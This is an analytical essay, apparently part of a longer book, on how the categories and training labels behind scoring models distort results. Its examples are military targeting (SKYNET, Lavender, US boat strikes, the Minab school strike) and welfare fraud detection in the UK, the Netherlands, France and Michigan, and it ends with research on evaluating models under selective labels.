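One of the slides shows that, among phones whose owners had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the model gave the highest score to that of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and he said that his contacts with them were part of his job. A reporter who covers an armed group travels to the places where its members are, takes calls from its intermediaries and may be careful with phones. His phone records look much like a courier's, and he does resemble a courier in that he carries the group's statements to the outside world.

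The slide also listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and gave his number in the classified database that supplies the terrorist watchlist. According to the NSA's own records, the model had therefore identified a terrorist. The same slide gave his employer as Al Jazeera, so whoever prepared it had an innocent explanation for why the model had flagged him.

Ars Technica suggested in a headline that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins correctly replied in the Guardian that the slides contained no evidence of this, since they described an attempt to find couriers and didn't show that anyone had fired a missile because of a score. The United States had found bin Laden by following a courier, so it had reasons to watch couriers rather than kill them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based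 on metadata", but he was not talking about SKYNET.

### Lavender and the meaning of 90%

Testimony about strikes is more direct for Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in other people. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

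The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand. It found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time and approved the list for general use. From then on, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The army's check was better than a test against training labels because intelligence staff looked at each case afresh. The sample was also large enough. With 300 cases, for example, the margin of error around 90% is about 3.4 percentage points. But the 90% referred to people's affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue crews. The laws of war protect most of these employees as civilians unless they join in the fighting.

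A source who had worked with the data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had put employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry into the training data. These included civil defence workers, who dig people out of collapsed buildings and put out fires. The source worried that the model would pick more civilians as a result, as we would expect from the earlier payroll example.

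If 90% of 37,000 people were affiliated with Hamas, 33,300 were affiliates. The reported check doesn't include how many of them were fighters. The shares below are invented, and the calculation assumes that none of the other 3,700 were fighters.

| Share of affiliated people who fought | Fighters among those marked | Precision for affiliation | Precision for fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33,300 | 90% | 90% |
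| 75% | 24,975 | 90% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 16,650 | 90% | 45% |

The army could have got its 90% in any of the three rows. If its checkers applied a stricter standard than affiliation and counted a rescue worker as a mistake, the top row would be close to the truth, but Abraham's account doesn't suggest that they did.

One officer said the number of targets changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the bar for what a Hamas operative was. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to list police officers and civil defence staff. The officer's "bar" could be the threshold, the definition or both. If the army lowered only the threshold, the system would list more people who were less likely to be operatives, even under the old definition. If it widened the definition, civil defence staff would count as correct results. Either change would make the early 90% figure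 a poor guide to the accuracy of later lists, unless the army checked again.

Some of the errors the officers described were unrelated to the definition. Lavender sometimes marked a man because he had the same name and nickname as a militant, or was using a phone that had once belonged to one.

The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives.

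The two accounts could both be partly right, since an army can keep a database and also score people, and busy officers may not follow a rule about verification. But the accounts conflict on whether the software makes predictions. In February 2023, before the war, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his team had started from known members of a group and used machine learning to find the rest. He too said that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the army had such a tool, but it doesn't show how officers used Lavender after October 2023. The main source for that is still the six anonymous officers.

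In a September 2024 analysis of the Israeli military's digital tools, Human Rights Watch linked Lavender to the technique from that lecture, which learns from positive and unlabelled cases and uses no list of confirmed civilians. Human Rights Watch warned that these scores measure how closely a person resembles people the army already regards as militants, and that this resemblance is poor evidence that the army may lawfully attack that person.

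The law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, also writing in 2024, argued that the law doesn't prohibit systems like Lavender and that their legality depends on how people use them. A commander may rely on a score as one piece of intelligence, as long as the decision to attack is reasonable given all the available information. That seems correct, but it makes the definition more important, because a commander can't reasonably weigh a score of 85 without knowing whether it estimates the chance that a man fights or the chance that he works for the government of Gaza.

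### Boats "affiliated with" a designated organisation

The US campaign against suspected drug boats also uses affiliation in place of identity. No public evidence shows that AI chose the boats, so the problem here is the category itself. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they say carry drugs for cartels and gangs, including some that the government designated as terrorist organisations that year.

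Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes the attack of 30 November 2026, the 73rd the government had disclosed. The military's Southern Command said "confirmed intelligence" had shown that the boat was involved in trafficking. It called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities. The Associated Press reported at least 246 deaths in the campaign up to that point, and the news agency UPI reported at least 249. After a later strike killed two more people, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gave a total of at least 248.

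After a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said officials had told lawmakers that the military did not have to positively identify the people on a boat before striking it. It did have to connect the boat with a designated organisation or an affiliate.

An Associated Press investigation in Venezuela in November 2025 suggests who can fall under such a rule. Relatives and neighbours of nine men killed in the early strikes told reporters that the men had been running drugs but were not "narco-terrorists" or gang leaders. The men included a fisherman and a former bus driver, and most were on their first or second trip, for which they earned at least $500. Relatives have reasons to play down what the dead did, and nine men are a small sample. But if the account is right, intelligence had correctly placed the men on a drug boat, so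 these were not record errors. The category covered hired hands and cartel commanders alike.

The administration's legal position, set out in a notice to Congress in the autumn of 2025, is that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the crews are "unlawful combatants". In an armed conflict, an army may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. According to press accounts of a classified Justice Department opinion, government lawyers also argued that the drugs are a military target because they fund the cartels' violence. If that argument is correct, the crew's identities matter much less, because the strike is aimed at the cargo.

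Opponents reject the first step, arguing that smuggling is a crime and that the cartels are not fighting the United States in the sense that the laws of war require. They say human rights law applies, and that officers should stop the boats and arrest the crews, as the US Coast Guard has done for decades. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, took this position in October 2025 and called for an end to the strikes. Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that the question was still open after the November 2026 attack.

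Under US law, designating a group as a terrorist organisation lets the government freeze its money, bar its members from the country and prosecute people who support it, but doesn't authorise killing its members. Even if there were an armed conflict, Heller's method would raise another problem, because carrying cocaine for pay is hard to describe as taking a direct part in hostilities. The government's argument about the cargo avoids that problem, but it relies on a US view that armies may attack goods that finance a war, which many other countries and legal scholars don't accept.

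### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

The category used in this case was sound. The United States meant to attack Iranian naval facilities, which are lawful targets in a war, and the definition excluded schools. The error was in US records, which classed the school as part of a naval facility. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said that officials would have taken the building off the target list if they had known it was a school.

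The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises how this happened, based mainly on a Los Angeles Times investigation. The building was once part of a naval site and later became a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A replacement for the database is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases also have no link to the official one.

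The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026, so what is known comes from officials who spoke to the press. Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry found US forces likely responsible and attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the software for developing targets had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Officials have admitted less in public. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and that President Trump said in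 June that "mistakes are made".

An error in a record can still be a crime. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessness. The mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had gone astray. It believed the United States chose the building as a target without doing everything feasible to verify what it was.

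There had been several chances to do so. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. US doctrine also includes vetting, an optional further check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Michigan Public (2026) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military and list places not to hit.

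People disagree about how much AI had to do with it. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The Decoder, the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI was to blame, and that Claude works with other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. O'Connor mentions media reports that list over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes.

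Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the site had probably been on a list that analysts built up over decades, and that officials had selected it in advance. They also thought AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the Pentagon responsible and groups Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified civilians in 2021.

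The evidence so far supports this view of where the error came from, since the faulty entry was years old when the war began. AI may still have made the error harder to catch. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, similarly said that AI that copies what militaries already do "can speed up that type of error".

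A model test against the official database would have counted the school as a correct hit, but somebody could have found the error with a recent photograph or a map. Some targeting experts now want software to compare the database with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. This check could find other schools that the database lists as naval sites, but it would not help a rescue worker in Gaza or a hired deckhand in the Caribbean whose record is already accurate.

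## Categories set by past investigations: fraud scoring

A welfare agency has thousands of closed investigations to learn from, while the NSA had only seven known couriers. To find benefit fraud, an agency usually labels the investigations that found an overpayment as positive and the rest as negative, then trains a model to rank current claims by how closely they resemble the positives. Investigators start with the highest-ranked claims.

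These labels are better than most in security work, because somebody has checked the claimant's payslips and worked out the correct payment. But an overpayment alone is not fraud, which also requires an intention to deceive.

### How an honest mistake gets the same label as a lie

Suppose an office overpaid four people by €600 each last year.

| Claimant | What happened | Deceived the office? | Label |
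|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Hid a cash job | Yes | Positive |
| Care worker | Entered her take-home pay in the box for pay before tax | No | Positive |
| Driver | Reported a pay rise on time, but the office took four months to process it | No | Positive |
| Tenant | Shares a flat with a man whom the office later classed as her partner | Depends on what she knew | Positive |

As in the benefits office described earlier, caseworkers close files without recording intent, and the engineers receive only the last column. The omission is understandable. A caseworker can establish an overpayment by arithmetic, but proving a lie takes interviews and sometimes a trial, so few files contain a finding on intent. If the agency used only convictions as positives, it would have few examples, and those would depend on which cases prosecutors chose to take.

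Mixing mistakes with fraud does harm because people who make mistakes often don't resemble people who lie. The chance of a mistake depends heavily on how much a claimant has to report. Suppose every claimant is honest but misreports a change in income 5% of the time. Someone whose pay changes once a year has a 5% chance of making a mistake that year. For someone whose pay changes every month, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A model trained on overpayments will therefore rank cleaners and couriers with irregular hours far above people on fixed salaries. If investigators visit 1,000 people from the irregular group, they will find about 460 with overpayments and no fraud. The model will still do well on its test, because the test also counts overpayments.

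### What counts as fraud in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tries to keep fraud and mistakes apart in its statistics. Each year its reviewers check a random sample of claims, most recently 13,043 of them, and sort the wrong payments by cause. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) defines three kinds of overpayment:

- Fraud means that the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand how this affected the benefit, and there is "evidence of fraud or a suspicion of fraudulent intent".
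- Claimant error means that the claimant made the same kind of misstatement or omission, but there is no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent.
- Official error means that DWP, a local authority or the tax office made a mistake or acted too late, and nobody outside it materially contributed.

The standard for prosecution is much higher, because investigators have to gather evidence that proves an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant can therefore count as a fraud case in the statistics even if no court would convict them, and DWP warns that its estimates "are not a measure of proven fraud". The lower standard makes sense for a survey, since a count of convictions would miss undetected fraud, but it would make less sense as grounds for treating a particular person as a fraudster.

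DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) gives the latest rates, for the financial year 2025-26. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, has a much higher rate than benefits as a whole.

| Cause of overpayment | All benefits, share of spending | Universal Credit, share of spending | Universal Credit, amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2.2% | 6.8% | £5.42 billion |
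| Claimant error | 0.6% | 0.9% | £0.69 billion |
| Official error | 0.4% | 0.8% | £0.61 billion |
| Total | 3.2% | 8.5% | £6.72 billion |

Fraud therefore makes up 81% of Universal Credit overpayments. The *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, gives the same figure. It is a share of the money overpaid and includes suspected fraud, so it doesn't show that four in five overpaid claimants cheated.

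Even careful summaries of the definition can leave out intent. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes fraud in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) as occurring when DWP considers that a claimant should reasonably have been aware of being overpaid. The care worker who filled in the wrong box might meet that shorter definition.

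### When a claimant doesn't reply

Reviewers often have to classify people they have never managed to question. If a claimant doesn't take part in the review, DWP suspends the benefit, later ends it, and initially records the case as fraud. DWP acknowledges that not all these people are committing fraud. Where it has little evidence, it looks at the case again:

- If the person claims again within four months, in the same circumstances and at a similar rate, DWP removes the fraud.
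- If the person claims again within four months but in different circumstances, the fraud stays.
- If the person doesn't return and reviewers had no earlier suspicion, DWP classes the case as inconclusive and leaves it out of the main estimates.

In the latest survey, 1.8% of sampled cases had no effective review and no evidence to explain why.

A similar rule applies to people who take part but don't send a document, such as a bank statement. DWP ends the claim and records the whole award as fraud. After four months, analysts check other data for an innocent explanation. Tax records might show, for example, that the claimant had started a full-time job.

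Until recently, analysts missed some returning Universal Credit claimants in this second look. DWP restarted their payments without asking for the missing document, so analysts had no grounds for removing these cases from the fraud figure. Staff now ask for the document and check it before payment resumes. When analysts applied the new method to the previous year's data, the Universal Credit fraud figure fell by £130 million, although what claimants had done that year was the same.

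DWP has reason to be suspicious when claimants don't reply to its survey. Someone with hidden savings will be reluctant to send a bank statement, and if DWP treated missing evidence as a sign of innocence, anyone could avoid detection by ignoring the survey. But people also fail to reply because they are ill, have moved or no longer need the benefit. DWP assumes fraud by default and corrects the classification later where the data allow.

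The order in which analysts count errors also favours fraud. Suppose a claimant received £300 too much, and reviewers find £250 of fraud and £100 of claimant error. These add up to more than the overpayment, so analysts count the fraud first, then only £50 of the claimant error. DWP notes that this may understate claimant and official error, though only a small proportion of these errors is left out and the total remains correct.

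DWP and its auditor also disagree about who is to blame for some overpayments. When claimants misstate what they receive from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though its own records show the payments. In the NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the head of the audit office repeats his view that these are official errors. DWP estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to account for income from other benefits.

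DWP has trained reviewers, outside auditors and written definitions, but still has to guess at intent in some cases. An engineer who inherits a table of old investigations usually has much less information to work from.

### A model that predicts refusals

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment, and repay it later. After DWP let people apply online, fraudsters exploited the change. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites an audit office finding of about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP responded with several new controls, including a machine-learning model that scores each request before payment.

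DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. It describes the label only as "historic Advances outcome data". UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP had trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals. The difference could matter because a referral records a suspicion, whereas an outcome records a decision. DWP has withheld its description of the training data under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention.

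More is public about how DWP judges the model. Requests with high scores go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee doesn't see the score or know that a model made the referral, and also receives some requests that the model rated low-risk. This makes it harder for staff to simply follow the model. But DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses payment. The referral would therefore count as correct whether the employee refused because a criminal had stolen someone's identity or because an honest applicant couldn't clear up a discrepancy.

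By this measure, the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. DWP built the sample from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which must mean that it took the same fraction of each group, because the ratio could never exceed 2 if half the sample had been high-risk. The ratio alone doesn't give the model's precision, the share of flagged requests that employees refuse, and DWP hasn't published the share of all requests they would refuse. If that share is 1%, the precision is 2.9%, and if it is 20%, the precision is 58%.

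The fairness assessment compares groups by how often the model refers their members and how often employees then refuse them. A figure of 2 means a group's rate is twice that of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Refusal rate once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
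| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers it a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, so it saw a problem with the results for people aged 55 to 65 but approved of those for couples. This is a strange way to read the table, because the last column compares precision between groups. Employees refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people, so the model is evidently much worse at choosing which couples to refer than which single people.

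The model's precision is almost the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so it passes the test of predictive parity described earlier. DWP still gives the model's higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, more than twice that for UK nationals, as a reason for retraining. Equal precision doesn't show that the model treats non-UK nationals fairly, because employees may be more likely to refuse honest people from this group whose documents are unfamiliar.

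DWP has concluded that there is little cause for concern about discrimination, but it could not test for differences by race or sex because too few high-risk claimants had answered its equality questions. It will retrain the model, which could bring the two columns closer together without making refusals a better measure of fraud.

The financial return has been small. NAO reports estimated savings of £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025 but gives no estimate of what the model cost. According to Trendall, employees refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. The savings come to roughly £630 per refusal, close to the average advance of about £570, so DWP seems to count a refused advance as money saved. If the applicant was honest, the refusal prevented no loss to the public. DWP's top official told MPs that its controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud. That is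 plausible, but the model can't be credited with all of it.

### A pilot that found fraud or error in 64% of cases

DWP has also used a scoring tool to choose housing benefit claims for local councils to review. In June 2024, the Guardian reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. In a pilot, 64% of the claims the tool flagged involved fraud or error, but when councils used it across the country, only about a third did. Some 200,000 people whose payments were correct had been reviewed.

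The drop could have several causes, such as a change in the mix of claimants or in how councils carried out the checks. It could also come from reviewing more people. Suppose a pilot covers the 100 claims with the highest scores and finds 64 wrong payments. A full programme then adds the next 900 claims, of which 270 (30%) have wrong payments. Reviewers will find 334 wrong payments in 1,000 claims, or about 33%, even though the model is as good as it was in the pilot.

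According to DWP, 18 in 100 housing benefit claims were wrong in 2025-26. If the rate was similar when councils used the tool, a third is about twice what a random check would have found. But both the 64% and the third include honest mistakes, so neither figure measures how well the tool found fraud.

### Rotterdam and France

In 2017, Rotterdam began ranking its welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build. The city suspended the model in 2021. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained it and published an analysis in March 2023. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, using 315 pieces of information about each person, and had labelled each case as fraud or no fraud. According to Lighthouse, this label didn't separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

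The reporters ran invented claimants through the model and varied their characteristics to see how the score changed. Being young, being a woman, being a parent and speaking little Dutch each raised the score. Some inputs recorded caseworkers' impressions of a person, including the person's appearance.

These findings could be explained by the label as well as by a bad choice of inputs. Someone who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to misunderstand a form, and a parent has more to report than someone who lives alone. Poor Dutch is a much better reason to expect a mistake than a lie. If the city had removed language from the inputs, the model could have used other details correlated with it, because the label would still have rewarded finding people who make mistakes. The section after next discusses Smart Check, Amsterdam's later attempt to design a fairer model.

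Rotterdam's training data also had the problem of selective labels, because they covered only people the city had decided to investigate. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, reduced this problem by training its model on checks of randomly chosen families. CNAF began using the model around 2010 and eventually used it to score more than 13 million households every month. Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports investigated the model in 2023, and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions.

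The score predicts whether a check would find a substantial overpayment. Low income, unemployment and certain benefits raise the score. Combining work with the disability allowance, which has complicated reporting rules, also raises it. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since people whose benefits depend on frequent declarations have more chances to make a mistake.

CNAF has defended the score as a way to find payment errors, and the label is sound for that purpose. Critics point out that the agency had also promoted the tool as part of its fight against fraud, which requires intent under French law. Random selection made the sample more representative of families, but the label still included no finding about intent.

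### How procedure can create a finding of fraud

In both of the next cases, officials did have a category for intent, but they let paperwork stand in for evidence of it.

Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to manage unemployment benefits. It compared what claimants had reported with information from employers. When the two didn't match, the system could open a fraud case, send a questionnaire and issue a finding without any employee looking at the case.

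Some mismatches arose because employers reported earnings for a whole quarter and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. A woman might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and honestly claim benefits for the other nine. Spread over 13 weeks, her earnings come to $400 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim.

The questionnaire then asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to answer, but the agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account that claimants had stopped using after their benefits ended. If they didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

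The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years. It concluded that 85% were wrong in the 40,195 cases the system had decided alone, and 44% were wrong in another 22,589 cases where employees had played some part. In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong, or 70%. Some of these people may still have been overpaid, since the review concerned fraud and people can be overpaid without committing it.

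The second error rate is a reason not to rely on human review as the only safeguard. An employee who sees the same mismatch and unanswered questionnaire has little more evidence than the computer used. A model trained with the findings as labels would have learned mainly to recognise people with uneven earnings who had stopped checking their accounts.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". These parents could not get debt relief or a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Officials were supposed to apply the label based on how a parent had behaved, but in practice they could apply it based on the size of the debt alone.

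Another rule made the debts large. The authority often demanded the whole allowance back if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that received €12,000 and couldn't document a €300 payment would owe the full €12,000, and the authority would then treat the size of that debt as a sign of serious wrongdoing. It could thus find intent because of a missing receipt, with no other evidence of what the parents knew or meant to do.

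The government later acknowledged that most of the qualifications it had checked lacked a proper basis. A parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The tax authority had also used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But officials decided on the qualification, so a fairer risk model would not have removed it.

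### When intent doesn't matter

Agencies have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that money paid by mistake is still public money. The NAO treats incorrect payments as irregular whether they result from fraud, claimant error or official error, because none of them follows Parliament's rules. The DWP tries to recover overpayments wherever the law allows, unless this would cause hardship or cost too much. For Universal Credit, the law lets it recover even overpayments caused by its own officials' mistakes.

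If an agency aims to find and correct overpayments, the label "received too much" matches the class it wants to detect. A model that places the care worker above the cook then ranks them correctly, because the care worker's payments are more likely to need correction.

DWP's Targeted Case Review works largely this way. Software flags Universal Credit claims that may be wrong, and caseworkers check them and correct the payments. NAO's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP reviewed about 1.15 million cases in three years, and that DWP estimates the corrections had already saved £581 million. For 2025-26, OBR puts the programme's savings at £0.7 billion and its cost at £0.3 billion. Most of that money would still have been worth saving even if every overpaid claimant had made an honest mistake.

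The argument stops working when the agency goes beyond a correction.

| Consequence | What the agency has to establish | Is an overpayment enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct future payments | The present amount is wrong | Yes |
| Recover the excess | The amount, and that the law allows recovery | Usually |
| Add a penalty for fraud | The claimant meant to deceive | No |
| Refuse an affordable repayment plan because of intent | The claimant acted with intent | No |
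| Prosecute | Dishonesty, beyond reasonable doubt | No |

Michigan could have asked people to repay real overpayments without deciding whether they had lied. It needed evidence of intent only for the penalty, and an unanswered questionnaire was very poor evidence. The Dutch demands were too high even before officials added the qualification. A family that had to repay €12,000 because €300 was undocumented was repaying more than it had been overpaid.

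Whether DWP recovers an overpayment sometimes depends on what the claimant knew. Personal Independence Payment helps people with the costs of a disability, and a condition may improve so slowly that the claimant can't tell when to report it. In such cases, DWP treats the benefit as correct until it reassesses the person. DWP puts these payments at £1.03 billion in 2025-26 and leaves them out of its headline figure of £660 million for the benefit. The labels for a large part of the group could therefore depend on whether an engineer counts these people as positives.

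Even what counts as an overpayment depends on a rule that somebody chose. Under the old UK system of tax credits, families received payments based on an earlier or estimated income, and the amount was corrected at the end of the year. At first, they could earn up to £2,500 more than expected without having to repay anything. In April 2006, the tax office raised this limit to £25,000, so a worker whose income rose by £10,000 no longer counted as overpaid. The measured overpayment rate fell from 23% in 2003-04 to 14% in 2007-08, which the OBR attributes to the narrower definition rather than a change in claimants' behaviour. A model trained on the older files would have kept flagging pay rises that no longer led to overpayments.

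An agency that says it only wants to pay the right amount should also look for people it underpays. In 2025-26, DWP underpaid claimants by an estimated £1.2 billion through official error. Claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own mistakes, such as failing to report a change that would have raised their benefit. In Disability Living Allowance, an older disability benefit, DWP found that 7 in 100 claims were underpaid and 2 in 100 were overpaid. A model trained to find overpayments treats underpaid claims as negatives, so it will tend to rank them at the bottom of the list, where nobody checks them.

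## How acting on a category produces evidence for it

When a model ranks a claim at the bottom of an agency's list, investigators don't visit the claimant, so the agency doesn't learn whether the model was right. Investigators do visit the claimants at the top, and the agency uses what they find to train and test next year's model. The agency's choices about whom to investigate therefore shape the evidence it uses to make later choices.

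### Two groups with the same overpayment rate

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people in the north of a city and 10,000 in the south, and overpays 5% of each group. Its investigators can make 1,000 checks a year. The north has a bad reputation, so they make 900 checks there and 100 in the south, choosing people at random within each area.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People overpaid | 500 | 500 |
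| People checked | 900 | 100 |
| Overpayments found | 45 | 5 |
| Recorded rate if everyone unchecked counts as "no" | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| Recorded rate among checked people only | 5% | 5% |

An analyst who enters "no" for everyone the investigators didn't check will make the north's overpayment rate look nine times as high as the south's. If the agency divides next year's checks in proportion to these rates, it will again make 900 in the north and 100 in the south, and again find about 45 overpayments in the north and 5 in the south. The model will seem to have passed a test, because 90% of the overpayments found will be in the north, as it predicted.

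If the analyst uses only the checked cases, both rates are 5% and the false difference disappears. This works because the investigators chose people at random within each area. Suppose they had instead visited only southerners reported by a neighbour, and found 20 overpayments among the 100. The south's rate would then look four times as high as the north's. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to know how the investigators chose each case, which a table of outcomes seldom includes.

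### Outcomes that a decision hides

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect are ill, so the results can misrepresent how well a quicker test works on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The standard example is bail. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether he committed a crime after release, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Judges also notice things that aren't in the file, so the people they release may differ from the people they detain even when their files look the same.

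A fraud visit reveals the outcome for the people the agency suspects and leaves everyone else's unknown, while detention does the opposite. Refusing a traveller entry to a country works more like detention. The officer never learns whether the traveller would have attacked anyone, so the agency can count him as a terrorist kept out without any risk of being proved wrong.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to test a model on such data without guessing what detained people would have done. The method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 reoffend. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the model scores as riskiest. If 90 of the remaining 700 reoffended,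 the model did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

The method can't test a model that would release more people than the lenient judge did. It also needs decision-makers who differ in leniency, and a security agency may not have them. If every border officer has to refuse everyone on a list, no officer's cases can show what those people would have done if admitted.

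Later researchers have worked out how much can be learned from the data without such a comparison. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains work by Ben-Michael and colleagues through his own experience helping a company score small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, the company could look up whether the applicant repaid. But when the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan, so there was no repayment to check. If there were 200 such people, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted if given loans.

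Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a randomised trial can measure whether officers decide better with a model's help than without it. For a model that decides alone, the same trial gives only upper and lower limits, though combining the results from both groups of officers can narrow the gap between them.

Exact answers require stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains such answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of being checked. The first assumption is likely to fail when investigators follow hunches, and the second fails when an agency never checks anyone with a low score.

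Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to do this where several experts consistently reject the same kind of case. The proposal assumes the experts are right, which may be reasonable for doctors who have each learned from their own patients. But security officers often agree because they follow the same manual, so this method would fill in the missing outcomes according to the manual's definition.

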